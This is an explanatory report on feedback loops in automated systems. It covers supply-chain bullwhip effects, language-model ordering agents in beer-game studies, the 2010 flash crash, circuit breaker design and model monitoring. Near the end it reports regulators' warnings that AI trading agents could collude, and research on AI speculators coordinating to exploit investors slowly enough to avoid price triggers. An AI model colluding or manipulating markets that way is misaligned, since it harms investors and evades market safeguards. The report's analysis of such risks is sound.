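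Chen and colleagues proved that if demand varies independently from week to week, the variance of the shop's orders satisfies

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{orders})}{\text{Var}(\text{demand})} \ge 1 + \frac{2T}{p} + \frac{2T^2}{p^2}$$

where $T$ is the lead time, counted as the number of weeks the stock must cover, and $p$ is the number of weeks in the average. The derivation is short. Each order equals $1 + T/p$ times the latest sales, minus $T/p$ times the sales that have just left the average. With $T = 2$ and $p = 5$, the multipliers are 1.4 and 0.4, and their squares add up to 2.12. The ratio equals the bound when the target is a fixed multiple of the forecast, and a safety stock that the shop recalculates each week can push it higher.

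Simchi-Levi's *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* defines $T$ as the delivery time plus one period, because the stock must also last until the next order. If delivery alone takes two weeks, $T$ is 3 and the bound rises to 2.92.

When firms don't share sales data, the bounds multiply. If three firms in a chain each have a bound of 2.12, the variance of the third firm's orders is at least 9.5 times the variance of demand, so the swings are about three times as large. In the worked example, the actual ratio is 13.5, because each rise is followed by a fall five weeks later, which makes the next firm's adjustments larger.

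If all three firms forecast from the shop's sales, their lead times add up instead. The formula with $T = 6$ then gives the third firm a ratio of 6.28. Its orders would rise by 22 cases and later fall by 12. Sharing the sales figures helps a lot, but each firm still adjusts its own target and passes on the adjustments of the firms below it.

None of these firms has made a mistake. A shop that never updated its target would reorder what it sold and cause no bullwhip effect, but it would miss a lasting change in demand. Averaging over ten weeks instead of five lowers the ratio for one firm to 1.48 but makes the forecast slower to respond. Chen and colleagues also found that firms that estimate a trend in demand send more variable orders than firms that don't, even when no trend exists, because the estimate itself adds variation. A shop that buys more elaborate forecasting software may therefore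 make its supplier's data worse.

Other causes include ordering in large batches, temporary discounts and the fear of shortages. Shortages can create a feedback loop, because customers who expect a supplier to ration its goods order more than they need, which makes the shortage worse. Arief (2026), in *deepbullwhip*, describes such a loop in the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022. A moderate rise in demand for home-working electronics led to panic ordering and double booking of factory capacity, and then to a glut that brought double-digit price cuts for memory chips by 2023.

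### When a low forecast hides demand

The bullwhip effect makes demand look more variable than it is, while a forecasting loop in airline ticketing can make demand seem to disappear. An airline sells some seats at a discount and protects the rest for full-fare passengers. Under the standard method, Littlewood's rule, it protects another seat as long as the chance of selling that seat at full fare exceeds the discount fare divided by the full fare. With fares of £70 and £100, the chance must be above 70%.

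The airline estimates that chance from past full-fare sales. But some people who would have paid the full fare buy a discount ticket if they can get one, so releasing more discount tickets lowers full-fare sales and the next forecast. Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) analysed this loop in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*.

Suppose a flight has 100 seats and 90 passengers. The first 60 to book would pay the full fare of £100 but prefer a £70 ticket, and the last 30 buy only full-fare tickets. The airline assumes it will sell as many full-fare tickets as it did on the previous flight, and reserves that many seats for full-fare passengers.

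| Flight | Seats protected | Discount tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 70 | £8,400 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 60 | £8,100 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 50 | £7,800 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 40 | £7,500 |
| 5 | 40 | 60 | 30 | £7,200 |
| 6 | 30 | 60 | 30 | £7,200 |

The first flight leaves with ten protected seats empty, so the airline concludes that it protected ten too many. It releases ten more discount tickets on the next flight, and people who would have paid £100 buy them. By the sixth flight, the forecast of 30 full-fare sales is exactly right, although all 90 passengers would have paid the full fare if the airline had offered no discounts.

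Kleywegt and colleagues simulated a flight with random demand and the same ratio of fares. The best protection level was 95 seats. An airline that ignored customers' switching and never updated its model would have protected 70. When the airline updated the level from its sales, the level fell to the worst possible value. The study's demand figures imply revenue per flight equal to about 96 full fares at the best level, 91 with 70 seats protected, and 71 at the worst level, so refitting the wrong model lost more revenue than leaving it unchanged.

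Counting the people an airline turned away does not solve this problem. Kleywegt and colleagues considered an airline that could see every full-fare request, even after the flight was full. Its figures still depended on how many discount tickets it had offered, because passengers who switched to a discount ticket were recorded as discount customers. The airline needs a demand model that includes the choice between tickets.

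A simpler version of the problem occurs when shops sell out. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries at 11 a.m. and records 100 sales when customers wanted 200. Suppose daily demand is equally likely to be 80 or 120, and a shop sets each new stock level to its average recorded sales. If it starts with 100, it sells 80 on quiet days and 100 on busy ones, so the average is 90. Stocking 90 lowers the average to 85, and the stock eventually settles at 80.

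Wang and colleagues published hourly sales and stock records for 863 perishable products in 898 Chinese shops. After restocking at 6 a.m., fewer than 2% of products were out of stock, but by 8 p.m. 26% were. Stockouts were more common when discounts were larger, so a promotion chosen by one system can make the sales data used by the ordering system understate demand.

### Language models as ordering agents

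Several recent experiments have put language models in charge of ordering stock. Most use versions of the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Each week, a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each decide how much to order, and they pay for holding stock and for failing to fill orders. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and goods take weeks to arrive.

Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, tested three small models on a similar chain in November 2026. The same model ran all four companies as separate agents. Customers wanted about 12 units per period, an order normally took three periods to arrive, and each game lasted 12 periods. Amar compared the models with two scripted policies, one that passed on each order unchanged and a standard order-up-to rule. Each setting used three sequences of customer demand. The ratio of order variance to customer demand variance, averaged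 over three games without disruptions, was:

| Who places the orders | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that passes orders on | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Order-up-to rule | 5.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 130.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 52.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 |

Across all games, including those in which a fire stopped the supplier's production, the models' retailer ratios ranged from 7 to 25, compared with 6 to 7 for the order-up-to rule. Batching was the main cause of the high ratios. One typical GPT-6 Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, even though placing an order was free. Every model still filled at least 94% of customer demand in every game.

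The figures for individual models are unreliable. When Amar reran GPT-6 Luna's games with the fire and the same customer demand, the supplier's ratio in one game rose from 8.0 to 134.2. In other games, some model calls failed, and the software recorded each failure as an order for zero units. A real supplier could not tell whether such an order came from a technical fault or from a customer who already had enough stock.

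In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) studied this variation by running the beer game 30 times with identical customer demand. With the model Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders differed little between runs, but the differences grew at each company further up the chain and as the weeks passed. Substantial differences remained even when customers bought exactly four units every week. The average cost with Qwen-3 4B was 1,585 and the worst run cost 2,847, compared with 3,927 and 8,644 for GPT-5 mini.

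Asking the model for 10 or 100 answers and taking the most common one did not help. A vote should have removed most of the variation if it had come from random wording or sampling. Long and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a stable ordering policy. Even so, average costs were 77% lower with Qwen-3 4B than with teams of students, and 33% lower with GPT-5 mini.

### Steadier than people, less steady than a formula

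Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, reported in April that language-model agents were much steadier than human players. They ran 32 games of 20 periods in each setting and compared the variance of orders with the results of two earlier experiments on people:

| Players | Mean order variance | Median order variance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.4 | 18.7 |
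| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.4 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.5 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 | 13.9 |
| People, University of Texas at Dallas | 8,434 | 20.5 |
| People, University of Wisconsin–Madison | 1,148 | 30.9 |

A few people who placed enormous orders account for most of the huge difference between the means. The medians are much closer, and GPT-4.1's is higher than the Dallas players'. The agents avoided the most extreme human mistakes, which matters because one enormous order can disrupt a whole supply chain, but their typical orders were only moderately steadier than people's.

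This finding is compatible with Amar's because Jiang and colleagues compared agents with people, who are notoriously bad at the beer game, while Amar compared them with a formula. An agent can do better than people and still do worse than the formula.

A second study from November 2026, *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026), is harder to reconcile with Amar's. It tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol over 40 simulated days. In normal weather, all four had average variance ratios below 1 at every company, meaning their orders varied less than customer demand. One likely reason is that the researchers told every agent the true distribution of demand, so the agents didn't need to forecast it. Under the same conditions, the order-up-to rule had ratios of only 1.06 to 1.19. The models also differed from Amar's,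 so we can't tell from the two studies how much of the improvement came from better models.

The four chains ordered steadily but cost 4% to 77% more than the order-up-to rule in normal weather, mainly because the two Claude models held more stock.

Joo and colleagues then warned every company that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the import port. Four days later, they revised the chance to 70% or 30%. A formula that added a small buffer at the importer saved about 1% of the chain's expected cost. Three of the four models ordered roughly two to four times as much extra stock as a formula whose buffer matched the expected shortage. Their retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, although the port didn't supply them directly, and this drew goods away from the importer before the port closed. The warning raised the average cost of all four chains, but the increase was statistically clear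 only for Opus and Sonnet, at about 7% and 16% of their normal costs.

In this experiment, the supply chains would have done better without the typhoon warning. This weakens a natural argument for using language models to order stock, which is that they can read warnings a simple formula would ignore.

### Remedies with evidence behind them

Sharing final customer demand has the broadest support. The theory predicts a large benefit, and in Long and colleagues' games, giving agents the current week's customer demand reduced costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped a weaker model, but the more advanced models did worse with these additions than with current demand alone.

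The evidence on sharing stock levels is mixed. Jiang and colleagues found that it lowered the median order variance for all four models, while Long and colleagues found that it brought little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that in Croson and Donohue's experiments with people, sharing stock levels reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

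Companies also need to count the goods they have already ordered. Suppose a wholesaler wants 20 units, has 5 in stock and expects 12 more. It should order 3. If it forgets the delivery, it orders 15, and it may repeat the mistake every week until the goods arrive. Jiang and colleagues found that all their agents gave too little weight to goods on the way. In Joo and colleagues' study, Terra counted 69% to 90% of them, compared with 34% for people in a classic experiment. Sonnet counted at most 27%, and its chain lost the most from the typhoon warning. That is an association in four models. Joo and colleagues did not test whether showing agents the combined total of stock and deliveries would fix the undercounting, but ordinary software could easily calculate that total before the agent sees anything.

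Smoothing means ordering only part of the gap between current stock and the target. If the shop in the first example ordered half the gap each week, its variance ratio would fall from 2.12 to about 0.7. This is like moving a model only part of the way at each retraining, and it has a similar drawback. Arief notes that stock recovers more slowly after a surge. The supplier benefits immediately from a customer's smoother orders, but the customer bears the risk of empty shelves, so the supplier may have to offer something in return.

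Wang and colleagues estimated what customers would have bought while products were out of stock, then trained forecasts on the corrected figures. This reduced underestimation of demand from 7.37% to nearly zero and improved accuracy by 2.73%. Nobody can observe demand for missing goods, so they tested the estimates by hiding sales from hours when the products were in stock. The method needs a record of when each product ran out, because daily totals don't distinguish a slow day from a morning rush that emptied the shelf.

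Limits on order size help with the extreme cases. A fixed budget cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for Qwen-3 4B, whose orders were already more sensible. Long and colleagues got larger improvements by training Qwen-3 4B on simulated supply chains, which lowered its average cost from 1,585 to 952 and its worst from 2,847 to 1,353. That training used experience from all four companies. When each company trained a separate model on its own costs alone, as separate firms usually would, orders became only slightly steadier and extreme orders continued.

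Upgrading the model at a single company can even do harm. Jiang and colleagues gave a stronger model to just the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer, with no information shared between companies. That company's costs fell, but the total cost of the chain rose. A firm that looked only at its own accounts would consider the upgrade a success.

### From the game to a real warehouse

The beer game has one product, one customer per company and usually a factory that can make any amount. Chen and colleagues' theoretical model also simplifies, by letting a company return surplus stock at no cost. The bullwhip effect is real, and *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) describes it as almost inevitable for individual products, though it also cites a project to remove it from a global supply chain for printer toner. The sizes measured in simulations are much less trustworthy. When Arief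 applied the same ordering rule to artificial demand and to real semiconductor sales, the severity of the effect differed by a factor of 155.

A low variance ratio doesn't guarantee low costs either. Arief cites research in which machine learning improved forecasts by 20% but didn't reduce inventory costs, and sometimes raised them, when running out of stock was far more expensive than holding it. A company testing an ordering agent should measure its costs and missed sales as well as its order swings.

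The number of customers may matter most for language-model agents. If a wholesaler serves 100 similar shops whose agents make independent random errors, those errors partly cancel, and the total order swings by a tenth as much, in percentage terms, as one shop's orders. A game with a single retailer therefore exaggerates this noise. But if all 100 shops use the same model and read the same typhoon warning, they will probably overreact together, and their errors won't cancel. The beer game also leaves out competition between the shops for the wholesaler's remaining stock, which could make the rush to order worse.

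## Stopping a cascade in automated trading

Trading programs read one another's prices and orders within a fraction of a second, so an error can spread before anyone notices it, whereas an ordering error can take weeks to travel from a shop to a factory. People therefore have to design a way to stop trading errors before they know what those errors will be. Much of what they know about how to do this comes from the 2010 flash crash.

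### The crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices collapsed that afternoon and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released the official account in a joint report on 30 September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length.

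A fund company, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a fall. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

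| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:28 | It falls another 1.7%, and fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
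| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities take place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the fall |

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and keep few holdings for long. They soon resold the contracts, often to one another. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Each resale counted as new volume, and the selling program was set to sell faster as volume rose.

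This is a feedback loop with trading volume as the shared variable. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands $k$ times within a minute, counting the program's own sale, and all other trading comes to $B$ contracts a minute. The program's sales, $S$, then follow

$$S_{t+1} = 0.09\,(B + kS_t)$$

so the loop gain is $0.09k$. If other trading is 20,000 contracts a minute, the results are:

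| Times each contract changes hands | Loop gain | Program's eventual sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1,978 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 3,273 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 18,000 |
| 12 | 1.08 | No limit |

*Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) describes how the resales also passed through the stock market. Firms that bought futures hedged by selling the matching shares. Other firms bought those shares and hedged by selling futures, which raised futures volume again. If a fraction $q$ of each sale goes to a lasting buyer, $(1-q)^2$ of the original amount returns to the futures market after one trip through the stock market. Even with unlimited trips in a minute, the gain passes 1 only if $q$ is below about 4.6%. So the loop could easily have sped up the selling, but it could have run away only if there were almost no lasting buyers.

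People first decided to sell and to use a program with no price limit. Software then set the pace, resold the contracts and triggered the five-second pause. Many trading firms' systems also paused automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to resume. Each of these pauses was a sensible precaution, but together they removed buyers from the market. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, kept arriving. Some met only placeholder offers to buy, as low as one cent, that firms never expected anyone to accept.

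### How much the selling program contributed

CME Group (2010), the owner of the futures exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. The second figure is weak evidence because the program's target was 9% of volume. That target kept its share small however much it sold, and any resales it caused would have added to total volume and reduced its share further.

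It is better to compare the program's sales with intermediaries' holdings. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of the intermediaries they studied, including high-frequency traders, never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so other investors had to buy most of them, and those investors had little reason to hurry unless the price fell.

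Trading after the pause supports CME's case better than CME's percentages do. The program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, and FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that one firm had executed only sell orders from 2:32 to 2:51. To finish by 2:51, the program had to sell about 7,000 contracts a minute, compared with about 2,600 before the pause, yet the price was rising. Fast selling was therefore not enough to cause a crash when buyers were present. Just before the pause there were almost no buyers, and the program, at its earlier average pace, would have used up the remaining buy orders in about 24 seconds.

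The role of high-frequency traders is also disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between these traders' holdings and prices was the same during the crash as on the previous three days. An earlier version of their work, which *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) summarises, concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. Those findings are compatible, because these traders normally buy as prices rise and sell as prices fall, and their selling pushes prices down further when few others are buying. In the simulated market of *Rock around the Clock* (2014), flash crashes occurred only when high-frequency traders were present. That result depends on the trading rules the simulation's designers chose, so it can't settle what happened in 2010.

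Another paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, offers suggestive evidence that trading between the futures market and the stock market broke down, which left the seller dependent on buyers in one market. There may also have been manipulation. In 2015, US authorities charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the next year. CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by repeating that the futures market had not caused the crash.

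The evidence supports treating the program as a major contributor, but not the only cause, in a market that was already short of buyers. Designers of safeguards therefore have to plan for missing buyers as well as a fast seller.

### An old story that looked new

The selling program read accurate figures. In September 2008, a cascade in the shares of United Airlines' parent company began with a true article that carried the wrong date:

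1. Early on a Sunday, somebody opened a 2002 article about United's bankruptcy on the website of a Florida newspaper, the *Sun Sentinel*.
2. Few people were reading the site, so its software listed the article among the most viewed business stories.
3. Google's crawler followed the link. The page showed no publication date from 2002, and Google News indexed the story as new.
4. On Monday, an employee of an investment research firm found it in a search and sent a summary to Bloomberg's terminals, which traders use for news.
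5. The shares fell from about $12 to $3 within minutes, and the Nasdaq exchange halted trading.

Software carried out steps 2 and 3, and a person carried out step 4. Both people and programs probably sold the shares, but the public record doesn't show how much each sold. Checking the date at any of the middle steps would have stopped the cascade.

The halt lasted more than an hour, long enough for United to deny the story, but the shares still closed 11.2% below the previous day's price. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench found in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (2011) that the price took about six trading days to return to the range their model predicted. The story also hurt other airlines' shares. A model trained on that week's prices would have learned from the false story even though the error was public knowledge by Monday afternoon.

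### Designing the stop

Anyone designing a stop has to choose what triggers it, what it halts, how long it lasts, what the system does in the meantime and how it restarts. The table compares the 2010 pause with the two main kinds of halt on US stock exchanges today.

| | CME's pause in 2010 | Halt in one share | Halt in the whole stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Waiting orders would move the price by more than 6 points | Price stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds (5% either side of the recent average for most large companies) | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous close |
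| What stops | E-mini futures | That share, on every exchange | All shares, on every exchange |
| Length | 5 seconds | Usually 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% |
| Meanwhile | Traders can enter and cancel orders, but none execute | The same | The same |
| Restart | Automatic auction | Auction on the share's main exchange | Auctions on each share's main exchange |

A price trigger works without anyone knowing the cause, so the same rule can catch a runaway program or a false story. However, it reacts late. Duffy (2010), then CME's executive chairman, told the US Senate that the E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second at the moment of the pause. A tighter trigger would act sooner but also halt ordinary trading more often. On 24 August 2015, single-share rules produced 1,278 halts in 471 securities, which made it harder for traders to value funds holding those shares.

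In 2010, it mattered which markets the halt covered. CME Group found that the E-mini stopped falling when CME paused trading in it, while shares kept dropping. CME presented this as a success for its pause, but it also shows that a stop in one market may leave the cascade running in another. FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options* quotes the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, on the remedy, which was to pause a share on all exchanges at once.

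How long trading should pause depends on who has to respond. In 2010, five seconds was enough for programs to enter new buy orders, but a person can't investigate a bankruptcy report in that time. The 2010 pause is a single case, and buyers might have returned without it.

The fallback needs as much thought as the trigger, as the placeholder offers show. When firms withdrew their real offers, only the placeholders remained, and the SEC banned such quotes later that year. Exchanges were able to cancel the trades furthest from normal prices because each trade had a time, a price and two known parties. An auction is a better fallback because it collects buy and sell orders before choosing a single price, so a few remaining offers can't determine the price alone.

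### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

The main objection to circuit breakers is that traders who expect a halt will sell early to avoid being trapped, which pushes the price towards the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's market halts in January 2016 are the best-known example of halts that may have sped up selling. New rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the market reached 7% within minutes of reopening after the first halt. On 7 January, it did so in about two minutes, and the regulator suspended the rules that night. After the first halt, traders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day, so it made sense to sell at once. But the market was also falling for other reasons, and we can't tell from those two days how far it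 would have fallen without the rules.

Other evidence is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues found in *The magnet effect of price limits* (2003) that share prices in Taiwan accelerated towards their upper daily limits, but they found only weak evidence of the same effect near the lower limits. In the United States, 7% falls halted the market four times in March 2020. In 2021, a working group of exchanges and other market firms reviewed those days and found no significant magnet effect, though its members had helped to run the system they were judging.

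The difference between the Chinese and US rules suggests spacing thresholds widely and keeping the early halts temporary. The first two US thresholds are six percentage points apart and neither closes the market for the day, so a trader has less to lose by waiting. Short halts and predictable restarts also help. A secret trigger would prevent traders from rushing to trade before a halt, but they might then withdraw whenever they suspected one was near.

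### What financial authorities expect from AI traders

The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. Authorities are now considering the effects of agents that choose their own trading strategies. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* summarises a paper in which the Bank warned that firms with similar models and data might take similar positions and sell together. The Bank added that better risk management and more personalised strategies could reduce this herding.

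The Bank of England's warnings have become more urgent, although it has not reported a market crash caused by AI agents. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall of its Financial Policy Committee told MPs that AI in markets posed no systemic risk at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026, the Bank wrote in a letter that it expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deployed more advanced AI. In November 2026, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). In its assessment that month, the committee considered agents at different institutions that respond to similar information or to one another (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

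In July 2026, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund warned of herding and flash crashes, according to *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026). The head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said that the pace of AI development had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse, as Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026) reported. Some warnings about AI and financial stability concern different problems, such as the high share valuations, borrowing by small investors and cyberattacks that Randall (2026) lists in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*.

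The most specific discussion of how to stop a cascade is in *Agents of change*, by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability (Breeden, 2026). Breeden asked whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

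Existing price triggers would halt a fall caused by AI agents. A switch that turned off only the agents would be harder to build, because someone would need to know which orders came from which model. Using it could also repeat the problem of 2010, when firms' own safety pauses removed buyers from the market. If AI agents supply much of the buying, halting everyone and reopening with an auction would probably be safer than removing the agents and letting trading continue.

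A price trigger could still miss harm that builds slowly. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who buy because prices are rising. Prices could then move a long way over several days without falling fast enough to set off the trigger.

### Stopping a slower system

Hospitals, lenders and retailers have the same options, with more time to investigate but fewer ways to undo the damage. Their closest equivalent to a trading halt is to freeze retraining, so the model keeps running but stops learning from data that may be wrong.

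Freezing one model can stabilise a whole group. In the earlier linear example, a group of three models settled but a group of four swung ever wider. If one of the four stops retraining, the other three settle. But the frozen model keeps whatever error it had at the time. A model frozen in round 2 would keep predicting 12.4 while the outcome settled at about 3.3. An organisation should therefore freeze a model at a version it has reason to trust, which may not be the latest. A system that acts on live data also needs a fallback, such as a fixed rule or a person's decision, because a frozen model still reads corrupted inputs.

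Capping the size of a single update gives people time to find an error. Suppose a fault would raise a lender's predicted default rate from 9% to 15% at the next monthly retraining. With a cap of half a percentage point per update, the rise would take a year. The cap is useful only if somebody investigates when the model keeps hitting it, since small steps can add up to a large error, as with the booksellers' prices. The cap also delays the response to a real recession by as much. A reasonable rule is to let the model exceed the cap once a person has checked the data behind the change.

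To return to the last trusted data, an organisation has to know when the error began, which may be long before anyone noticed it. It also needs dated copies of the data, the model and the code that connects them. Reverting without a tested procedure can make an error worse, as it did at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, in August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order, staff had installed new code on only seven of eight servers, and obsolete code on the eighth began sending millions of unintended orders. Staff responded by removing the new code from the other seven, which activated the obsolete code there too. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

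A rollback also can't undo the effects that wrong decisions have already had on people. A lender can delete a false default from its training data, but the borrower may already have paid a higher rate for two years. A hospital can't go back and give a patient the treatment it withheld last spring because of a wrong score. Trades are easier to reverse, since an exchange can cancel one the same afternoon.

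Finding every copy of a bad value is usually the slowest part of stopping a cascade. In the United case, correcting the newspaper's page would not have corrected Google's index or the message on Bloomberg's terminals. A team should search its own tables first, then anything calculated from the value, such as averages, scores and models trained since it appeared. The search is much easier if every record includes a source identifier and arrival date. The team can practice by timing how long it takes to find every copy of one harmless value.

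Other organisations need a notice that gives the wrong value, the right one and the dates affected. Undeclared consumers won't receive a private message, so the correction should also appear in the public feed or file that carried the mistake. A warning should go out before the corrected values go live because, as Sculley and colleagues observed, downstream models may have adjusted to the error.

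The restart can copy the exchanges' practice of accepting orders before executing any. A repaired model first makes predictions that nobody acts on, and staff compare them with outcomes and with the fallback. Because the model's owner has the most to gain from a quick restart, somebody else should approve the model's return, using criteria the organisation wrote before the failure. When several models are involved, the upstream one should return first so that the others don't retrain on values that are about to change again.

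## Monitoring for errors that cross between organisations

Organisations can freeze a model or roll back its data only after someone notices a problem. When an error passes from one organisation to another, the evidence is usually split between them.

### Who can see what

Suppose the hospital with the kidney model sends its records to a regional database, and a software company uses them to train the mortality model. The hospital can see the kidney scores and perhaps what doctors did about them, but it doesn't know who trained on its records. The company sees that patients with alarming blood tests die less often than before. It can't see the kidney model's warnings, so it may assume better drugs caused the change. A ward that buys the mortality model sees only a reassuring score. Each of the three could check its own part carefully and find nothing wrong.

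An organisation can even miss some of its own outcomes. When Davis and colleagues checked the readmission model at Vanderbilt, they noted that they might be missing patients who had returned to other hospitals. If a change in care had sent more patients elsewhere, readmissions would have seemed to fall.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need to Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a similar split in AI supply chains. One company may supply a language model, another may host it, and a third may add instructions, safety filters and a database before offering the product to users. Each company normally sees and controls only its own part. In one of the paper's examples, an employee tells a workplace mental health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis,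 and a language model responds as if it were one. The employee's moment of stress ends up as a formal report, although every component may have worked as its maker intended.

Neumann and Singh argue that errors that cross between organisations would be hard to catch with current audits. Most audits of a language model test it alone, or vary one component while holding the others fixed, so they miss what the components do in combination. Audits of the finished product can catch a bad result but often can't explain it, because they don't examine how the product works inside. Publishing the model's weights helps only partly, because the software around the model may still be closed. Neumann and Singh suggest tracing how data and behaviour change at each component between the model's release and the user's screen.

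Their cascades run through connected software, so they can at least be traced. But even a perfect trace of the mortality model's software would stop at a hospital record, because the kidney model's influence came through a doctor's decision.

### How long a change takes to show

Suppose a hospital discharges 2,000 patients a month, and 10% of them are readmitted as emergencies within 30 days. Local family doctors then start using a model that picks out discharged patients for a follow-up visit, and the readmission rate falls to 9%. The hospital has its own readmission model and doesn't know about the doctors' model.

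It should now record 180 readmissions a month instead of 200. But the monthly count varies by about 13 through chance alone, so the drop is only 1.5 standard errors. A gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, turns up about one month in seven when nothing has changed. After $n$ patients, the size of the drop in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{0.10 - 0.09}{\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90 / n}}$$

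A common threshold for an alarm is three standard errors, which takes 8,100 patients, or about four months.

That calculation compares readmissions with a fixed rate of 10%. Many monitoring systems instead compare outcomes with the current model's predictions, and if the hospital retrains the model every month, the predictions move too. The table gives the average running total of missing readmissions, in standard errors, ignoring random error in the retrained model:

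| Months since the change | Never retrained | Retrained monthly on the last 12 months | Retrained monthly on the last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 2.11 | 2.02 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 2.98 | 2.61 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 4.22 | 2.99 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 5.16 | 2.80 | 0.43 |

A model retrained only on the latest month of data adapts to the change at once, and the signal fades before it can trigger an alarm. If the model is retrained on a year of data, the signal takes eight months to reach the level it reached in four with the fixed model, and then declines. In both cases the retrained model ends up well calibrated, and the hospital's dashboard shows no problem.

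The hospital can remedy this with little effort by keeping a frozen copy of the old model, whose predictions nobody acts on, and comparing outcomes with those predictions as well. Davis and colleagues give related advice about models that compare the quality of care between hospitals. They recommend maintaining those models centrally, so that a local departure from the prediction is still informative.

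### A monitoring plan

The upstream organisation should begin by logging which predictions its staff acted on, a record it also needs for retraining. A log misses indirect effects, such as when a doctor has learned from the scores what to look for and no longer opens them. It also misses chatbots that staff use without permission. The main practical difficulty is knowing whether a prediction changed treatment, because a click on an alert doesn't prove that it did, and asking doctors to record their reasons takes time. A log showing that a doctor ignored a correct warning might also become evidence in a lawsuit, so staff have a reason to record as little as possible.

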